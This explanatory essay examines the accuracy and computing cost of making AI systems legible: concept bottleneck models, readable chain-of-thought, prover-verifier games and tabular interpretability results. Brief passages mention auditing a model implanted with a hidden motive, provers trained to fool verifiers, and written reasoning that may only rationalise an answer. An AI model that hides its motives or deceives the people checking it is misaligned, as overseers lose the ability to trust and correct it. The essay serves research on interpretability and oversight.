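# The capability cost of making AI systems reason in human concepts

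## What does it mean for an AI system to reason in human concepts?

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers by comparing the network's answers with the right ones over many examples and adjusting the numbers a little each time, so no programmer writes the rules the network follows. The trained network is often very accurate, but the people who built it usually cannot say how it gets from question to answer. Some researchers therefore build systems that must reach their answers through ideas people already have names for. Others train systems to write out their reasoning or their solutions so that somebody can check them. Both approaches aim for legibility, the degree to which people, or weaker AI systems standing in for them, can follow and check what a system produces. Making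 a system legible may require a developer to give up accuracy, computing power or money, and this loss is called the legibility tax.

### Between the photograph and the answer

A network that identifies birds receives a photograph as a grid of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last layer produces a score for every species. The lists in between are the network's representation of the photograph, and each position in a list is a neuron. Language models are built the same way. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the company's Claude models turn words into long lists of numbers, then produce words from those numbers.

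Training shapes this representation, and ordinary training judges it only by whether the network names the species correctly. One network might hold a number for "curved beak" while another divides up birds in ways no birdwatcher would recognise, but training scores them the same if they name equally many birds correctly. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that such representations "have no reason to be interpretable". They work at Guide Labs, which builds interpretable models, so they have an interest in the claim, but it follows directly from what training rewards.

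Researchers who look at single neurons find them hard to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, describes neurons whose activity matches no human concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

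A popular explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, so its state is a point on a plane, and it must represent three properties. Training can give each property its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. A readout of one property then also picks up minus one half of each of the others, which does little harm as long as the three rarely occur together. If all three occur at once, the directions cancel and the layer's state is the same as if none had occurred. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that no decoder could tell the two cases apart.

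Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can mix properties even in a layer with plenty of room. For example, "curved beak" might raise both of two neurons, while "red wing" raises one and lowers the other. The two properties then have distinct directions, but neither neuron stands for either property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore warns against inferring superposition from mixed neurons alone. Not every neuron is mixed, however. *Probing the Probes* (2025) cites work in which individual neurons often correlate with human concepts, as well as work that finds neurons no easier to interpret than random directions. Neurons can therefore match human concepts, but nothing in training guarantees that they will.

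An AI system may use concepts that people have no words for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines categorize the world differently. Their example is the 37th move of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised top players, and the general idea behind it, if there was one, still has no name. They also cite a case from chess in which researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, which suggests that people may be able to learn a concept even if it has no name.

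### A vocabulary for birds

A concept vocabulary is a fixed list of human-named properties that a model must use to describe what it detects in an input. The standard example comes from CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. For each photograph, one crowd worker recorded which of 312 attributes were present, such as wing colour and beak shape. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) cut the list to 112 yes-or-no concepts and, because the workers' labels were noisy, used the majority vote within each species. If workers labelled most of the crows as having black wings, every crow got that label, including any whose wings were out of the picture.

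Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a quantity the model computes with, paired with a human-readable description of what the quantity stands for. This definition carries over to other kinds of data. The description can be as broad as "sports" or as narrow as a particular method for training networks, as long as a domain expert could tell whether it applies to a piece of text. However, the description can fail to match the quantity. A number labeled "curved beak", for example, is of little use if it rises and falls with something else.

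Whoever writes the list of concepts also decides what the model can express. A list is complete if, once the concepts are known, nothing else in the photograph would help to name the species. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists are typically incomplete.

### Where the human vocabulary enters

Koh and colleagues put the vocabulary inside the network. In a concept bottleneck model, one layer has exactly as many neurons as there are concepts. A first function g turns the photograph x into 112 concept scores, and a second function f turns those scores into a species, so that the prediction is f(g(x)). Training can fit both together by minimising

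species error + λ × (sum of the concept errors),

where λ sets how much the concepts count. At λ = 0 the concept labels have no influence and the model is an ordinary one. For the birds, Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01.

This design guarantees that the photograph can affect the prediction only through the concept scores. It also allows intervention. A birdwatcher who sees that the beak is straight can correct the "curved beak" score, and the model predicts again. However, the design does not guarantee that the scores mean what their names suggest. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, note that a model may infer "curved beak" from cues to the species as a whole, and a score may carry information beyond its concept, which is known as leakage.

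With language models, people can ask for readable reasoning instead. Many of these models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can draw on all of ordinary language rather than a fixed list of concepts. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a Google DeepMind paper, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) grade such reasoning from 0 to 4 on two scales. The legibility scale measures whether the person who posed the question can follow the text. Confused reasoning can still score well, but reasoning written entirely in a different language from the question scores zero, even if it is clear. The coverage scale measures whether the text includes all the steps needed to reach the answer.

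A good score means that a person can read the reasoning and get from it to the answer. It does not establish that the same reasoning produced the answer inside the network. That property is usually called faithfulness, and Emmons and colleagues hold that nobody can yet measure it directly. They argue, however, that a model needs the written steps to succeed on hard enough tasks. On an easy task, the text may be a rationalisation of an answer the model had already reached.

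The last option is to ignore the reasoning and make the finished solution checkable. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker model, the verifier, judges whether they are correct. Ideally, the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them, while rejecting every wrong solution, even from a prover trained to fool it. Real models meet these conditions only approximately. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish this from explanation, which describes how the prover reasoned, accurately or not. A checkable solution lets someone confirm the result regardless of how the prover reached it, and a system can have either property without the other.

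These approaches would produce very different outputs for the same bird. A bottleneck model would pass a score of 0.9 for "curved beak" to its next stage. A language model with readable reasoning might write that the beak curves downwards, which rules out most finches. A checkable solution would name the species and list marks that a novice could check in a field guide to confirm it, though the system may have relied on different ones.

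### Constraining a model or explaining it afterwards

Instead of training a system to reason in human concepts, a developer can let it form whatever representations serve the task and look for human concepts in it after training. This doesn't reduce accuracy, because the model isn't changed, but the resulting explanation of its reasoning may not be reliable.

Koh and colleagues compared probes with bottleneck models on bird images. They trained each probe, a simple linear formula, to recover one concept from the activations of a finished unconstrained model. The probes got about 9% of the concept labels wrong, against 3% for the bottleneck models. On a second task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays, the typical error in the concepts was 0.68 with probes and 0.53 with a bottleneck. The probes also gave no clean way to intervene, because even a formula that predicts "curved beak" well does not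 show how to alter the activations to change that concept without changing the others. Madsen and colleagues add that a probe can be perfectly accurate about a property the model never uses.

Newer tools produce sentences instead of scores. In a method that Anthropic published in May 2026, one copy of a language model turns an activation into text, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The text is judged by how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. In one test, Anthropic gave auditors a model with an implanted hidden motive. Auditors with the tool identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for those without it. The tool sometimes produces made-up details, and it generates hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) for every activation.

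Some methods don't fit clearly into either category. Gao and colleagues severely constrain a network by forcing most of its connections to zero during training, but they supply no list of concepts, and people name the parts later. In one small model trained on Python code, they traced how it picks the right closing quotation mark through 12 components and 9 connections, and they labelled one neuron a "quote detector". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, train a solver only to be correct, then train a separate translator to rewrite its solutions in checkable form while keeping the answers. The solver's own solutions don't have to be checkable, but the translator is an extra model to train and run.

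### Stating the cost

The simplest measure is the accuracy gap, which is the unconstrained model's accuracy minus the constrained model's on the same task and data. Koh and colleagues' jointly trained bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% of the birds and their standard model 17.5%, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. Whether that gap is small depends on how it is expressed, since it also means the bottleneck model made about one seventh more mistakes.

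The capability cost can also be measured as the extra computing power a legible system needs to reach the same accuracy. Gao and colleagues put this at 100 to 1,000 times for their sparse models, in both training and use. The distinction matters because a developer trains a model once but runs it for every answer. Madsen and colleagues report that their language model comes within roughly 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times more computing power. This figure is not comparable to the first, because the models differ in both score and computing power, and the rival models come from other developers with their own training recipes. Madsen and colleagues' comparisons of otherwise similar models with and without concepts are better suited to isolating the capability cost.

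Labelling concepts also takes work. The bird data has 312 attributes for each of 11,788 photographs, which required about 3.7 million judgments before anyone trained a model. Madsen and colleagues could not have people label text on the scale they needed, so they built an automatic annotator that applied a library of over 33,000 concepts to more than a trillion tokens. Espinosa Zarlenga observes, however, that models built without human labels still tend to perform worse than opaque networks. But labels can also reduce the amount of training data a model needs. On the knee x-rays, one of Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models matched the standard model with about a quarter of the training examples. This is useful where a doctor is already looking at each image and can note a few findings.

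All these figures depend on the baseline, and a weak baseline makes the constrained model look better. Koh and colleagues' standard model never saw the concept labels. They also trained a second model with the labels as an extra learning signal, but left it free to predict the species from anything in the photograph. It misidentified only 16.2% of the birds, so the gap grows from 2.4 points to 3.7 against this baseline. The second model is not strictly unconstrained, because its training went beyond the task, but it is the fairer comparison for anyone who already has the labels and is deciding how to use them.

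On the x-rays, the joint bottleneck had a typical error of 0.418 on a four-level scale, clearly better than the standard model's 0.441. But the model with concept labels and no bottleneck reached 0.425, and the difference between it and the joint bottleneck is within the variation between training runs. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the labels, not from forcing the prediction through the concepts.

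Another control helps show where the loss on the birds comes from. The standard model also had a narrow layer of 112 neurons, but without assigned meanings. Removing that layer changed its error from 17.5% to 17.3%, a difference well within the noise. Compressing a photograph of a bird into 112 numbers therefore has almost no effect on accuracy when the meanings of those numbers are left to training.

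## Why would a fixed set of human concepts cost accuracy at all?

On the bird photographs, reducing each image to 112 numbers barely lowered accuracy when training could choose what the numbers meant. Accuracy fell further when people fixed the meanings. Fixed meanings can lower accuracy in three ways: the list may omit something the answer depends on, the final step may be too simple to combine the concepts, or the model may misread the concepts in the input. A single accuracy gap combines the effects of all three, although each needs a different remedy.

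### What the list leaves out

Let X be the input (a photograph), Y the answer (the species) and C the true values of the concepts on the list. The information lost by knowing only the concepts is

I(X;Y|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C).

H is entropy, the average uncertainty measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a settled fact has none. The vertical bar means "given", so H(Y|C) is the uncertainty about the species that remains once someone knows every concept on the list. H(Y|X,C) is the uncertainty that remains once they have also seen the photograph. The difference between the two is the information about the species that the photograph adds to the concepts.

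This difference is never negative, because extra evidence cannot raise uncertainty on average. It equals the average divergence between p(y|x,c), the species probabilities given the photograph and the concepts, and p(y|c), the probabilities given the concepts alone. The loss is therefore zero exactly when the two agree for every photograph that can occur, which is the condition for a complete vocabulary. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that real problems typically fail this condition. Espinosa Zarlenga gives two reasons, which are that labels are expensive and that it is hard to know in advance which concepts a future task will need. A list without "scales", for instance, will work badly for recognising reptiles.

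A small example shows how much a gap in the list can reduce accuracy. Suppose the input is three fair coin tosses, each recorded as 0 or 1, and the answer is whichever value comes up at least twice. A model given all three bits is always right. If the vocabulary includes only the first two, the model can still be certain of the answer when they agree, which happens half the time. When they disagree, the answer depends on the missing bit, and any guess has a 50% chance of being right. Accuracy is therefore ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%. The remaining uncertainty is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½ bit, so the vocabulary loses half of the one bit needed to determine the answer.

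However, losing more information does not always reduce accuracy further. If the vocabulary names only the first bit, the best guess is to repeat that bit, which is again right 75% of the time, but the lost information is now about 0.81 bits. Naming the second bit recovers 0.31 bits, which helps show when to trust the answer but does not make more answers correct on average. An incomplete vocabulary reduces accuracy only where the missing information would change the best guess.

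Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure completeness through accuracy instead. They designed their score for explaining networks that are already trained, but note that it also works for a dataset on its own. To compute it, they subtract the accuracy of random guessing from the best accuracy the concepts allow, then divide by the same difference for the full model. For the two named bits, this gives (75 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 0.5. In their own example, the answer is the exclusive or (XOR) of many fair bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If the vocabulary names every bit except one, the score is zero, because the missing bit is equally likely to make the total odd or even. The number of concepts in a vocabulary is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost by using it.

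### Combining the concepts, and reading them

Even a complete set of concepts can reduce accuracy if the step that turns concepts into an answer is too simple. Developers often want that step to be simple enough to read. One example is a linear rule, which multiplies each concept by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is above a threshold. If the task is to compute the XOR of two bits and both bits are concepts, then I(X;Y|C) = 0, but a linear rule still fails. It would have to score (1,0) and (0,1) above the threshold, and (0,0) and (1,1) below it. In any weighted sum, the first two scores add up to the same total as the last two, so the rule cannot get all four cases right. It can get at most three right (75%), for example by answering yes whenever at least one bit is 1.

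The accuracy is the same as in the majority example, but here nothing is missing from the list. A more flexible final step, such as a small neural network, solves the problem completely, but people can no longer read how the concepts lead to the answer. A developer could also keep the linear rule and add "exactly one of the two" to the list.

The experiments in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) separate the effect of an incomplete set of concepts from the effect of an inflexible final step. In one task, models add two handwritten digits, with the digits as the concepts. This set of concepts is complete because the digits determine the sum. Models with a flexible final step reached high accuracy from the concepts alone, while models with a linear final step were either very inaccurate or relied on extra, unlabelled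 information from the images. In a second task, which used photographs of celebrities, the listed facial attributes were insufficient, so a better final step could not fully recover the lost accuracy.

The remaining cost comes from misreading the input. Koh and colleagues measure concept accuracy separately from task accuracy for this reason. Their bird models got 3% of concept labels wrong, which is three or four concepts in a typical photograph. Errors can also compound. If a model reads each of two bits correctly 90% of the time, independently, and then computes their XOR perfectly, its answer is right only when it gets both bits right or both wrong, which happens 82% of the time.

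Misreading is especially relevant for the bird labels. All photographs of a species carry the same labels, so if no two species share a full set, the true labels identify the species and the vocabulary is complete. Any accuracy gap must then come from reading or combining the concepts. But the shared labels require the model to report features that a photograph may not show. An unconstrained model can ignore those features and identify a crow from its head and bill. With a shorter list, missing concepts matter again. When Espinosa Zarlenga varied the number of bird concepts, the models that let through the least information beyond the concepts lost the most accuracy.

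### Why the cost is often zero

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the strongest case against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls the belief that this trade-off is necessary a "myth". Her main evidence comes from tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a meaningful quantity such as age or number of past offences. She argues that deep networks often have no significant advantage over much simpler models on this kind of data.

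Tabular data avoids two of the three sources of accuracy loss. The columns are already human concepts, so the concepts are the whole input and I(X;Y|C) is zero. The model also doesn't have to recognise the concepts, because somebody has already recorded them. Only the requirement that people be able to read the rule combining the columns can reduce accuracy.

Rudin's reason for expecting this cost to be small is the Rashomon set, named after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as every model f in a class F whose training loss is within a tolerance θ of the best in the class:

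L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ.

If many different models fit the data about equally well, one of them may be readable. Semenova and colleagues prove a version of this, assuming that every good model has a simpler model within a distance δ of it and that small changes to a model change its loss only slightly. Each ball of radius δ inside the Rashomon set (the set of models that fit about equally well) then contains a simple model, so the set has at least as many accurate simple models as the number of non-overlapping balls that fit inside it.

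The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that a simple model is always nearby. In the majority example, there may be infinitely many accurate models, but every model restricted to the two named bits is wrong a quarter of the time, so none is close to an accurate one. A large Rashomon set therefore doesn't help if the vocabulary lacks a concept that the answer depends on. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. As an indirect check, they suggest running very different algorithms on the same data. If the algorithms reach similar accuracy, the set is probably large, and it is worth searching for a readable model.

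Rudin's best-known example is predicting whether someone will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, a short list of rules performs about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with more than 130 inputs. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. But COMPAS is a weak baseline because experts designed it by hand. Rudin also cites more persuasive comparisons, in which standard machine learning methods do no better than readable ones.

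She adds that readability can raise accuracy. When her team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But interpreting the results let the team find and fix errors in the data, which improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

### Noise, and newer tests on tables

Later work attributes large Rashomon sets mainly to noise, meaning that identical inputs can have different outcomes, as when only one of two people with the same record is arrested again. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that noise leads analysts to choose simpler models, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) summarises the steps. Noise makes a model's measured loss vary more from one sample to the next, so complex models fit accidents in the training data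 and do worse on new data. An analyst who notices this switches to a simpler class of models, where a larger fraction of the models performs nearly as well as the best one. Across 19 datasets, that fraction fell as decision trees and linear models became more complex.

Noise also shrinks the accuracy loss from a missing concept, but does not remove it. Suppose a quarter of the answers in the majority example are flipped at random. The unconstrained model then scores 75% and the model with two named bits scores 62.5%, so the gap falls from 25 points to 12.5. No amount of additional data would close the remaining gap.

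Evidence from the past year or so mostly supports Rudin on tabular data, as long as "readable" is not limited to the simplest models. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven such datasets using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Logistic regression, a linear method, was close to the best model on one dataset (0.701 against 0.716) but far behind on another (0.358 against 0.974). A decision tree reached 0.932 on that second dataset using the same columns. As with XOR, most of the linear model's deficit therefore came from its form rather than from missing concepts. The readable neural network that *XNNTab* proposes stayed within 0.01 of an ordinary network on all seven datasets. It trailed XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on six of them, by up to 0.064.

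Rudin (2025) makes the same distinction in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. Her "simple" models are carefully optimised trees and additive models. An additive model gives each column of data its own curve and adds up the results, so it can let the risk of rearrest fall with age and then level off, whereas a linear model has to use a straight line.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports an even smaller gap. It modifies a large pretrained network for tables so that each prediction comes with explicit weights on the training examples behind it. Over 55 datasets, the main version averaged 82.87%, compared with 82.91% for a control with the same fine-tuning and 83.33% for the strongest version of the original. A user can see which past cases counted but not fully why the model treats them as similar, because it compares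 them in a learned representation of 512 numbers. Showing these weights is a weaker requirement than reasoning in named concepts, so the result is weak evidence of how much a concept vocabulary would reduce accuracy.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. Some methods were reliably better than others at predicting a number. For choosing between two classes, the best method varied so much that measurable properties of the data could not predict it. Because all 16 methods were interpretable, the study doesn't measure how their accuracy compares with that of unconstrained models. But it shows that a developer may need to try several interpretable models before concluding that interpretability reduces accuracy. Methods that explicitly search for small models also took much longer to train, so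 an interpretable model can require more computation even when it loses no accuracy.

### Photographs and text

Rudin acknowledges that the argument is weaker for images. Her 2025 essay limits it to noisy problems and notes that very complex networks dominate vision and language. She classes these as non-noisy because, for example, a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair. Rudin and colleagues add that when a complicated function determines the labels without any noise, the Rashomon set can be extremely small. But noise is not the whole explanation. They point out that nearly any method can read a standard set of handwritten digits, which is not noisy, because the digits are so distinct.

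Language fits this account less well. Predicting the next word is noisy in Rudin's sense, because the same opening words can continue in many ways, yet large networks still lead by a wide margin. A better explanation may be the other condition in her original claim, that the data come with meaningful features. Pixels and words don't come with the relevant concepts already labeled, so a model must find them itself, and missing or misread concepts again reduce its accuracy.

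For images, Rudin changes what counts as interpretable. She describes networks that compare parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs. They classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow, for example, because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known examples. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from. But they had no fixed set of human concepts to reduce their accuracy, because training chose the parts to compare and learned how to judge similarity.

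## How much accuracy do concept bottleneck models lose?

Networks that choose their own parts to compare avoid most of the accuracy loss, but they aren't restricted to human concepts. A concept bottleneck model must use a list of concepts that people fixed in advance, so it shows more directly how much a human vocabulary reduces accuracy. On the bird photographs alone, published accuracy losses range from slightly below zero (a small gain) to more than 38 percentage points.

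### Two losses and three ways to train

A bottleneck model usually starts from a backbone, a network already trained to recognise images. Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to serve as the concept layer, then add a small network or a single linear layer as the final stage.

Training uses two losses, which are numbers that measure how wrong the outputs are. The concept loss compares each predicted concept with its label. If the label is "curved beak" and the model gives that a probability of p, the loss is −ln p, or about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. The task loss applies the same formula to the probability of the correct species. Koh and colleagues combine the two losses in three ways:

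- Independent training fits the two stages separately. The final stage learns species from the true concept labels, so in use it meets mistaken concepts that it never saw in training.
- Sequential training fits the concept stage first, then trains the final stage on its predictions. The final stage can therefore adapt to typical mistakes.
- Joint training minimises a weighted sum of both losses, so the species labels also shape the concept scores.

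The jointly trained model had the 2.4-point gap on the birds. The independent model got 24.0% of the birds wrong and the sequential one 24.3%, so both were more than 6 points behind the standard network. All three bottleneck models got 3% to 3.5% of the concepts wrong. Joint training may have improved the concept scores that matter most for identifying the species, or it may have increased leakage.

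Accuracy also depends on the form of the scores. Koh and colleagues' joint model passes on raw scores, which can be any number. When they passed on probabilities between 0 and 1 instead, the error rose to 22.4%, but correcting the concepts by hand worked better than it did with raw scores.

### Why the x-ray model lost nothing

The knee x-ray dataset has 36,369 examples from a study of people at risk of arthritis. The model grades severity through ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The typical error was 0.418 for both the joint and sequential models, 0.435 for the independent model, and 0.441 for the standard network, so none of the three concept models did worse on average than the standard network.

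This is probably because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade, so the list is nearly complete. The radiologists also labelled each x-ray separately, whereas every bird of a species got the same labels.

Koh and colleagues work out mathematically when a bottleneck should help. They assume that each of k concepts is a weighted sum of the input's d numbers plus noise, and that the answer is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise. With enough training data, an independent bottleneck's excess error (the part that better training could remove) is at most this fraction of the standard model's:

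(k/d × σ²_Y + σ²_C) / (σ²_Y + σ²_C),

where σ²_Y and σ²_C are the noise variances of the answer and the concepts. Suppose there are 10 concepts and 1,000 input numbers, and the concepts have a tenth of the answer's noise. The fraction is then (0.01 + 0.1) / 1.1, or one tenth. If the concepts are as noisy as the answer, it is about one half. It stays below 1 whenever there are fewer concepts than input numbers, so in this setting the bottleneck never loses. However, the derivation assumes that the answer depends on the input only through the concepts, which rules out an incomplete vocabulary from the start.

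A bottleneck model can also become more accurate when a person corrects its concepts. When Koh and colleagues replaced two predicted x-ray concepts with their true values, the typical error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When they replaced all ten, the independent model did best, because its final stage had trained on true values. These corrections came from stored labels, so corrections from radiologists, who sometimes disagree, might help less.

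Concept bottleneck models can be more accurate than standard networks when image backgrounds change between training and testing. In another test, Koh and colleagues pasted birds of each species onto one type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, and the joint bottleneck got 48.2% wrong. Because species share concepts, each concept appeared against many backgrounds in training, so the bottleneck relied less on the background.

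### Attempts to close the gap

Most vocabularies are less complete than the radiologists'. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, respond by giving each concept more room. For a concept such as "white wings", their model computes two vectors (lists of numbers), v⁺ for when the concept is present and v⁻ for when it is absent. It also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and passes on

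p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻.

A person corrects the concept by setting p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the vectors. Training includes random corrections so that the final stage learns to respond to them.

These models were about as accurate as networks trained without concepts, or more accurate. On a task with celebrity photographs, they were 5 points more accurate. But that task had 256 classes and only six yes-or-no concepts, which allow just 64 combinations. That is too few to tell the classes apart, so the vectors probably carried much more information about each photograph than whether the six concepts were present.

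Concept embedding models still need concept labels for the training images. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) removes this requirement by converting a trained network. Example images from another dataset, or text descriptions, are used to find a direction in the network's representation for each concept, and only the final layer needs training. On two collections of skin-lesion images, models with as few as eight concepts matched the original network's accuracy. The loss was much larger on the bird images, where *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) lists the post-hoc model at 59.6%, against 76.7% for the unconstrained network.

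Oikarinen and colleagues also automate the vocabulary. They ask GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, for the features that matter most in recognising each class, then drop entries that are too long, too close to a class name or to each other, or absent from the training images. CLIP, a vision-language model trained to match images with captions, scores how well each remaining concept fits each image. A new layer learns to follow those scores, and a final layer connects each class to 25 to 35 concepts.

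Accuracy was 74.3% on the birds and 72.0% on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, where the unconstrained network scored 76.1%. Part of the loss comes from allowing so few connections per class. An ordinary network with an equally sparse final layer scored 76.0% on the birds and 74.4% on ImageNet, so the concepts themselves account for about 1.7 points of the loss on the birds and 2.4 on ImageNet.

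A language model can also suggest concepts that no photograph shows. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found suggestions such as "warm to the touch" for skin lesions. They instead take candidate concepts from the trained network, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 names each feature by comparing images that activate it with images that don't. It then labels about 1,000 images for whether the named concept is present, and a new concept layer learns from those labels. This costs about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for ImageNet.

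De Santis and colleagues also compare models whose explanations are equally short. They count how many concepts it takes to cover 95% of the contributions to a class's score, and adjust each model until the average is five. With this limit, their own model lost 3.0 points on the birds and 4.0 on ImageNet, while the label-free method lost 18.6 and 14.0. Much of the label-free method's published accuracy therefore depended on many small contributions, which a person would struggle to follow. A method that takes general concepts from CLIP lost 38.5 points on the birds with a ResNet-50 backbone.

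### How the gap depends on the baseline

The table adds results from *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), whose models share concepts only between similar classes. A negative gap means the bottleneck model was more accurate than the baseline. The concept counts listed for Zhao and colleagues are estimates, calculated from a published score that combines accuracy with the number of concepts.

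| Task | Source | Backbone | Concepts | Unconstrained baseline | Bottleneck | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | Koh and colleagues, joint | Inception-v3 | 112 | 82.5%, standard network | 80.1% | 2.4 |
| Birds (CUB) | Oikarinen and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 211 | 76.7%, standard network | 74.3% | 2.4 |
| Birds (CUB) | De Santis and colleagues, five per decision | ResNet-18 | 278 | 76.7%, standard network | 73.7% | 3.0 |
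| Birds (CUB) | Zhao and colleagues | CLIP ResNet-50 | about 500 | 67.4%, linear classifier | 70.1% | −2.7 |
| ImageNet | Oikarinen and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 4,505 | 76.1%, standard network | 72.0% | 4.2 |
| ImageNet | De Santis and colleagues, five per decision | ResNet-50 | 2,648 | 76.2%, standard network | 72.2% | 4.0 |
| ImageNet | Zhao and colleagues | CLIP ResNet-50 | about 2,400 | 72.6%, linear classifier | 74.0% | −1.4 |
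| Skin lesions (ISIC2018) | De Santis and colleagues, five per decision | ResNet-50 | 73 | 79.4%, standard network | 72.8% | 6.6 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | Zhao and colleagues | CLIP ResNet-50 | about 43 | 79.8%, linear classifier | 83.4% | −3.6 |

Zhao and colleagues' negative gaps are weaker evidence than they look. Their baseline is a linear classifier on the output of a frozen CLIP network, and on the birds it is 15 points less accurate than Koh and colleagues' standard network. Their bottleneck model also learns from concept labels that a second CLIP model helped to produce, which the baseline doesn't have.

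A strong baseline makes the loss look larger. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) compared their bird models with an unconstrained network that reached 91.9% accuracy. Their bottleneck models scored between 63.9% and 77.8%, or 14 to 28 points lower. The strong baseline explains only part of this gap, since even their best model scored below the 80.1% that Koh and colleagues had reached six years earlier. On another set of animal photographs, the same methods trailed the unconstrained network by 0.7 to 7 points.

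*Concept bottleneck models for interpretable variable star classification with Gaia DR3* (Yin, 2026) reports a small loss of accuracy in sorting stars whose brightness changes into types. Its models use data from the Gaia space telescope and classify each star from 12 named physical quantities. The "hard" version, which passes each quantity on as a single number that an astronomer can correct, was right 94.4% of the time, 1.4 points less than an ordinary neural network (95.8%). With a linear final step, accuracy fell to 90.7%, so the way the model combined the concepts affected accuracy more than the decision to use them.

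XGBoost, another unconstrained model, outperformed the neural network at 99.8%, 5.4 points above the bottleneck model. A looser bottleneck model reached 99.1%, but astronomers cannot directly correct its concepts.

### When to expect a small gap

The gap is most likely to be small when experts already use the listed concepts to decide the answer, as radiologists do when they grade arthritis. It also helps if the final step is flexible enough to combine the concepts and if training lets the two stages adapt to each other. Identifying bird species is harder because the model must distinguish 200 similar classes by details that a photograph may not show.

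A good backbone raises accuracy with or without concepts. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) compared bottleneck models with a baseline linear classifier on four backbones, using 100 ImageNet classes. With ResNet, the oldest backbone, their best bottleneck model scored 90.1% and the baseline 91.3%. With Perception Encoder, the strongest, the scores were 96.1% and 96.6%. The gap shrank from 1.2 percentage points to 0.4, but the relative difference in mistakes hardly changed. The bottleneck model made 14% more than the baseline with ResNet and 12% more with Perception Encoder.

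Tapli and colleagues also use distillation, training the bottleneck model to match both the baseline's scores for every class and the correct answers. In one ResNet version, this raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, closing about a third of the gap with the baseline. On a harder task, recognising types of places, it closed less than 2 points of a nearly 14-point gap.

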